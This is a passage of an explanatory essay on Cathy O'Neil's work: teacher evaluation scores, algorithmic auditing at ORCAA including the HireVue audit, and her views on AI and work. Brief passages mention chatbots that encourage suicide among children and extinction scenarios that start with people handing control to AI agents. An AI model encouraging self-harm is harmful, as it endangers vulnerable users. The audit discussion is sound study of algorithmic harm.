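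The long-run findings therefore can't settle the dispute for either side. Even if they hold, they concern averages over many classrooms, and a model that is right on average can still be unfair to a teacher with one bad year. I wouldn't be surprised if value added helps a district study its schools, but a single year's score is a poor reason to fire a teacher.

### A reply from Washington

O'Neil's book begins its case against teacher scores with Washington, D.C., where the district fired the bottom 2% of teachers under its evaluation system after the 2009–10 school year and another 206 teachers a year later. Resch, who had built value-added models for the district, wrote in *Beware Hyped Claims of WMD* (2016) that the book misrepresented them. Test scores initially made up half of a teacher's evaluation and later 35%, with classroom observations among the other measures. Only about 20% of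 teachers had value-added scores. Five technical reports described the model, so it wasn't secret.

Resch is right about the documents, and the book's description of a "fiercely guarded corporate secret" looks wrong for Washington. New York refused to give O'Neil the formula, which is better evidence of secrecy, although the outline of the method was available there too.

Resch's point about the other measures is less decisive. If observers give most teachers similar marks, the test scores can still determine who comes last, even at half the weight. Resch also argued that the observations would reveal a faulty model, because district leaders would notice if its scores consistently differed from the observers' marks. That would work for a model that was wrong in the same direction every year, but random error is harder to notice because it affects different teachers each time.

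O'Neil wanted districts to compare the scores with other ways of judging teachers before relying on them. Readers of her 2014 post pointed her to studies that compared the scores with principals' ratings, and she replied that a correlation was not enough. But principals also make mistakes, and one reader described a principal who bullied good teachers until they left. If the scores have to match principals' ratings before anyone trusts them, they will also have to match the ratings of principals like that one.

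### The Shame Machine

In *The Shame Machine* (2022), O'Neil turned to businesses that profit from humiliation. A skin-cream company, for example, shames people about wrinkles and sells them a supposed cure. She told SuperDataScience that social media companies get users to shame one another and then sell advertising to the skin-cream company. She thinks shame can also do good, as when it helped to end apartheid, which South African law could not do. She judges shaming by whether its target has a choice and a voice. Nobody chooses to have wrinkles, and someone in a two-second video can't explain what happened just before it. Politicians usually have both a choice and a voice, so she considers them fair targets. The test leaves hard cases open, such as how much choice a person with an addiction has.

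### AI Skeptics and the future of work

O'Neil considered writing a sequel to *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but thought it would take four years and be out of date when it came out. Instead, she started a podcast through her nonprofit, OCEAN. She announced it on 3 January in *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (O'Neil, 2026), with her colleague Jake Appel as co-host and five episodes ready. Guests have included the economist Daron Acemoglu and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who left a mathematics professorship to work on safety at OpenAI.

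O'Neil told SuperDataScience in July 2026 that the full automation of digital work was far beyond what she found plausible. She asked whether you would eat at a restaurant because of a glowing review written by an AI. Most people probably wouldn't, but the example doesn't show much about digital work. The review is unhelpful because nobody ate the food, and a review by a human who hadn't eaten there would be no more useful. She also argued that AI writing and music are bland because models smooth out what is already on the internet.

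That account fits badly with what O'Neil wrote a few months later. Her autumn 2026 essay *Frontier AI Cannot Be Audited* describes teams of AI agents that solve longstanding mathematical problems. She calls them "relentless and clever" and says they do things nobody thought of. Such systems can still write dull emails, but if they can do original mathematics, blandness is no longer a good reason to think most digital work is safe.

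O'Neil expects AI to degrade workers more than replace them. She draws on Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which describes how managers following Frederick Winslow Taylor studied skilled workers and wrote down what they knew. Metalworkers had once chosen the blade and the angle themselves. Afterwards the company owned that knowledge and could hire lower-paid people to feed sheets into a machine. O'Neil thinks office workers now face what truckers and teachers faced before them, and hopes this will make them more willing to take the workers' side.

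The podcast's host, Jon Krohn, gave his own career as an example. He said the technical skills he had built over 20 years had lost much of their power to protect his career, now that Claude Code, a programming tool, could quickly test machine-learning ideas for him. (Its maker, Anthropic, was one of the episode's sponsors.) O'Neil didn't dispute this. She replied that she was "kind of a techno optimist" and that how society treats workers is a political choice.

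Krohn's story partly supports her. He still has a job, but his skills are worth less, much like the metalworkers'. But he chose the tool himself and seems to get more done with it, and a machine has taken over some of his digital work, the coding he used to do by hand. For someone whose whole job was that coding, the difference between degradation and replacement could be small.

O'Neil's example of customer service also raises doubts about her claim that AI isn't really replacing people. She conceded that AI would replace some digital work, and told Krohn that it had already replaced customer service representatives because companies can get away with it, not because it works well. If she is right, AI can replace people without doing the job as well as they do, so bad output is weak evidence that a job is safe.

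### Chatbots and human extinction

O'Neil's strongest objection to current AI products concerns children. She ranks chatbots that encourage suicide among the most terrifying algorithms, and she also dislikes the idea of a chatbot as a friend or coach. She argues that social media made teenagers anxious about other people's judgement, and that they can now use chatbots to avoid it. In her view, a 13-year-old who is nervous about inviting a friend over needs to practise with friends. She predicted that data would not show that chatbots help with such anxiety, but she hadn't yet seen the data.

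O'Neil does not expect AI to wipe out humanity. In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, an essay of 16 September 2026, she wrote that the extinction scenarios she had read begin with people handing control of money, power grids or weapons to AI agents. She thinks people won't do that, because the agents make silly mistakes and keep breaking into things, and the public already distrusts them. She worries about criminals using large numbers of agents to empty bank accounts. Her "not-crazy prediction" was that within two years banks would disconnect from the internet and customers would have to collect cash in person.

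O'Neil's argument depends on people acting on their distrust. Two days later, she posted a headline about Mastercard joining Visa in letting AI agents shop for customers, a small version of the handover she had said would not happen. She worried that "we are moving in exactly the wrong direction".

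## How does O'Neil audit algorithms, and with what results?

While she was writing *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil worked as an independent data scientist for the Illinois attorney general in a case against a payday lender. She told SuperDataScience that the company forced borrowers to buy "fake insurance". Illinois capped interest at 36% a year, but with the insurance, the loans cost more than 500%.

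She didn't name the lender, but the details fit a suit that the attorney general, Lisa Madigan, brought against CMK Investments, which traded as All Credit Lenders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out the state's allegations in *People Of The State Of Illinois v. CMK Investments, Inc* (2014). The loans had a stated interest rate of 18% to 24%, but borrowers also had to pay an "account protection fee". In return, the lender would suspend interest and fees for up to a year if a borrower lost a job or government benefits. On the 18% loans, the fee was at least $10 for every $50 owed, and it came due every two weeks.

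Suppose someone owes $500 for a year on those terms. The lender charges $90 of interest, half the $180 the cap would allow. But the fee is $100 every two weeks, or $2,600 over the year. The total is $2,690, a rate of 538%.

The minimum payment covered only the interest and the fee, so a borrower who made every scheduled payment would still owe the full amount at the end. According to the complaint, one woman borrowed $450 and paid back about $900 in three months, when interest alone would have come to $27. An agent told another woman, who was retired, that the fee protected her in case she became unemployed.

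All Credit Lenders replied that its contracts disclosed the terms, including a warning in bold type that minimum payments would not reduce the debt. The judge let the case go ahead anyway. The company settled in 2016, according to NextGen Financial Services Report's *Lenders Beware* (2016). It had to stop collecting on accounts with excessive fees, reimburse customers who had overpaid and make no more loans above 36%. The settlement did not resolve whether the fee legally counted as interest.

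The evidence for O'Neil's part in the case is her own account. She said that employees "forgot" how the business ran once they had to testify, but that she had all the data and could work out how it ran. By her account, she found that the insurance never got used, drew a graph that persuaded the judge, and helped calculate the repayments. She said the judge told the company to pay people back, which slightly simplifies a settlement, though she also said that the state had forced the company to settle.

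She took two lessons from the case. First, the lender had no sophisticated software, only rules that its staff followed, but she could audit those just as well. She now says she audits bureaucracies. Second, her measure of harm disappeared when the case ended, and she thought every lender should have to publish it each quarter.

### How ORCAA looks for failures

O'Neil founded ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing) in October 2016. An audit starts with one specific use of a system, because the same score does less damage when it is only used to sort applications into piles than when it is used to reject people.

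The auditors then list everyone the system affects and ask how it could fail each of them. O'Neil told McGarrity and Moolla in an interview, *Cathy O'Neil, Algorithm Auditor, Author of WMathD*, that asking "For whom does this fail?" is "the only thing we do". An organisation that deploys an algorithm has usually checked that it works for the organisation. A welfare office, for example, may know that a fraud detector saves money without knowing how many honest people it accuses. ORCAA puts the people and their worries on a grid it calls an Ethical Matrix, and identifies the failures that would be unacceptable to someone.

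In the last step, the statistical one, the auditors turn a worry such as "this lender is unfair to Black students" into something they can count. It could mean that the lender wrongly turns down more Black applicants than white ones with the same qualifications, but then someone has to decide what counts as qualified. O'Neil made a similar point about the Apple Card in Mak (2019), *It's This Invisible System of Harm*, saying that the lender would have to define fairness for each group the law protects. Because these choices are debatable, she always runs more than one test.

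ORCAA describes the measuring as a loop in which the auditor chooses a protected group and an outcome, measures the gap, accounts for any legitimate reason for it, and measures again. For example, 400 men and 400 women might apply for a job where a hiring tool gives interviews to 60% of applicants with a certain certificate and 20% of those without.

| | With certificate | Without | Interviews | Rate |
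|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 100 | 180 + 20 = 200 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 300 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 30% |

The 20-point gap disappears when the auditor compares people with the same certificate. The tool may be fine if the job requires the certificate. But if the certificate has little to do with the work, the tool is shutting out women for no good reason, and adjusting for the certificate hides this. The arithmetic is the same either way, so the result depends on whether the auditor accepts the certificate as a legitimate factor.

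Insurers often don't record race, so ORCAA has to infer it, which adds error. After the audit, ORCAA can help a client build a "cockpit", a set of gauges with thresholds that warn the client when a system in use starts to go wrong.

O'Neil prefers working for regulators to working for companies. If she audits one insurer, she can tell it to improve but can't say whether it is bad compared with other insurers. A regulator can ask every insurer the same question, set a standard from the answers and tighten it over time. ORCAA has worked on such rules with insurance regulators in Colorado and Washington, D.C., according to Amstat News (2023).

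### Why it is easier to prove harm to a group

O'Neil told SuperDataScience that most harm from algorithms is statistical. A hiring system may be biased against women, but it could still have turned down a particular woman for a valid reason.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the system passes 500 of the men and 400 of the women. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times, so the system is almost certainly biased. But of the 600 women who failed, 500 would have failed even at the men's rate, and nobody can tell which 100 failed because of the bias. The chance that any one of the 600 did is only about one in six, which is too low to win a case in which she must show that bias probably caused her to fail.

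This is why O'Neil looks for evidence about whole classes of people, and why compensation usually goes to everyone the system could have harmed. It also means a victim can't do much without the company's data.

### The HireVue audit

ORCAA's best-known audit is of HireVue, which sells software for video interviews. In 2019, AI researchers called its analysis of candidates' faces "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). HireVue said it commissioned outside evaluations partly to build trust.

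ORCAA conducted the audit in April and May 2020 and published *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that December. The audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for students and other early-career applicants, not the custom ones it builds for individual employers. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions and played psychometric games, and the software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the use case ORCAA examined, the highest scorers got an in-person interview, the lowest were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

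ORCAA spoke to HireVue's teams, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The conversations produced four main concerns.

| Concern | HireVue's response |
|---|---|
| Score gaps between groups | Already tested for gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and age; was still studying accents |
| Assessments that don't work for everyone | Was already phasing out facial features; changed how it handled very short answers |
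| Candidates who opt out or give up | Found signs that some groups gave up more often; planned a survey |
| Candidates who don't know what the test is looking for | Added a video showing how the games work; arranged free practice through college career centres |

HireVue's main test for score gaps was the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use as a rough check. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75 = 0.93, above the minimum of 0.8. HireVue also tested whether chance could explain a gap. It would not release an assessment that failed both tests.

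HireVue had people score the roughly 5% of videos that contained too little for its algorithm to analyse. ORCAA found that candidates from some ethnic groups had their videos sent to people more often, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data had enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed this gap. But ORCAA did not report what scores those candidates then got, and an algorithm may well score "I don't know" lower than a sympathetic person would.

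ORCAA concluded overall that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". This claim is narrower than it sounds, because ORCAA checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and a model can do that by copying the reviewers' prejudices. The tests for score gaps would catch some of this. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of whether it had made the promised changes.

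HireVue put the "work as advertised" line in a press release on 12 January 2021 (HireVue, 2021). Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected in Fast Company that HireVue had cited an audit that "supposedly exonerated its algorithms from bias" (reposted by Low, 2021, as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*). In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but said that turning it into marketing undermined the whole field.

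HireVue replied that it had published the report and that the press release specified which use the audit covered. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the two companies had picked a representative one together.

Some of this reply doesn't hold up. ORCAA had written that the use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to pick a challenging use. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that readers also had to sign a legal agreement to see the report. But Zuloaga also said that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access, and ORCAA chose not to examine the code or the training data.

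O'Neil said she could not comment, but her firm had made the publicity easier. Its report put the favourable verdict first and ended by praising HireVue for volunteering, which the firm called evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias".

### Who pays the auditor

O'Neil had learned the danger from the ratings given to mortgage securities before the crash, and she wanted ORCAA to set better standards. She also expected her book to frighten companies into hiring her, since a biased hiring algorithm can break the law, but in 2026 she said this had "not really" happened.

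O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason she didn't get an auditing job was that the company's lawyers objected, telling her "we don't want to be the next cigarette company". If an audit finds a problem that the company can't fix, the company can no longer say it didn't know.

O'Neil's example is Optum, a health-care company. She says that soon after founding ORCAA, she warned Optum's executives that their algorithms might be racist, and they answered that they weren't going to worry about it or pay her to. Her account is the only source for the meeting. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science that a widely used health-care algorithm, which the press identified as Optum's, underestimated how ill Black patients were. This happened because the algorithm predicted costs, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. O'Neil had made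 a similar criticism of recidivism scores. The study makes her warning look sensible, but it can't show that an ORCAA audit would have found the problem.

Auditors have few willing clients, which gives them a reason to be lenient with the ones who pay. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication. Nondisclosure agreements cover most audits, so outsiders can't compare a strict auditor with a lenient one.

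O'Neil proposes that regulators decide what companies must measure and that companies publish the results regularly. This would help, because an auditor who has to report a set figure has less room to flatter a client. The proposal is somewhat at odds with her view that auditing can't be a checklist, which she repeated in Frazier and O'Neil (2026), *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill*. One answer is to set a different standard for each industry, as she has tried to do in insurance. Farley and Lansang (2025) go further and argue for compulsory audits by professional auditors under government oversight.

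New York City already requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools used to hire people in the city or from it. HireVue says that in January 2023 it began a new round of outside audits, covering race, gender and combinations of the two, to meet the proposed rules. ORCAA also sells these audits to employers and vendors of hiring tools. A law like this creates demand for audits, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

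O'Neil told SuperDataScience in July 2026 that Illinois had passed a law that week requiring audits, perhaps only of AI systems, and that Connecticut had recently passed one too. She said such laws would take effect in 2027 and that many of them required auditing. She was very excited, and she also has a commercial interest because her firm sells the kind of audits these laws would require.

### Working for the other side

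ORCAA also became one of the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group the federal government set up to work with outside organisations on AI safety. But O'Neil says her private clients disappeared after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. They had come to her because they feared regulators and lawsuits. Federal agencies also stopped working with ORCAA on these issues, though it still had work from state attorneys general and law firms.

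Around then, a TikTok representative asked her for the third time to help defend the company in a lawsuit over harm to young women. She refused, because she thought TikTok was harming them, and realised she wanted to work for the other side. Most of the lawyers on that side couldn't afford her, so she set up OCEAN, the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network, to offer them free data analysis.

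OCEAN has worked with Meetali Jain, a lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to AI chatbots. O'Neil has also testified in a lawsuit against an education company accused of taking students' data and scoring them without their parents' permission. She says companies in such cases often argue that the person would have been harmed anyway. She tells the lawyers which data to ask for so they can look for the same pattern among many children over time.

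O'Neil thinks lawsuits now move faster than regulation, and calls juries of angry parents "our last resort". She pointed to a recent case in which a jury found against social media companies over a girl's anxiety and depression, and said the case succeeded because "lobbyists didn't infiltrate the jury". She had found judges harder to persuade a few months earlier.

Investigators at the insurer GEICO sued for unpaid overtime in New York and wanted to proceed as a class. They relied on O'Neil to show that one method could calculate everyone's losses, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Data Science Expert Was Not Allowed to Opine on Uncompensated Hours* (2026). She proposed to compare the hours that some investigators remembered working with the tasks in GEICO's database to estimate how long each kind of task took. She would then use those times to estimate each investigator's total hours,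 and subtract the hours they had reported to find the unpaid hours.

If the model allows three hours for an interview and one for a report, an investigator who did 40 interviews and 60 reports in a month would have worked 180 hours. If the investigator reported only 160, GEICO owes pay for the other 20. But if this investigator's interviews actually took two and a half hours each, the total falls to 160 and GEICO owes nothing. The method works only if task times are fairly uniform, which the data could test.

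O'Neil had seven months of records for 34 investigators but had not built or tested the model, which she conceded was a "thought experiment". The court rejected her opinion as unreliable, noting that she had no known experience of such investigations, and refused to certify the class. According to Bloomberg Law's *GEICO Workers in Unpaid Overtime Class Fail Certification Bid* (2026), it also refused because the investigators' accounts differed on how long they had worked and how their supervisors had responded to requests for overtime. A finished model might therefore not have been enough to get the class certified.

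The criticism of her work is still fair, and she made a similar one herself when she complained that New York had no way to evaluate its teacher scores. She says that in Illinois she analysed the lender's data before asking a judge to believe her.
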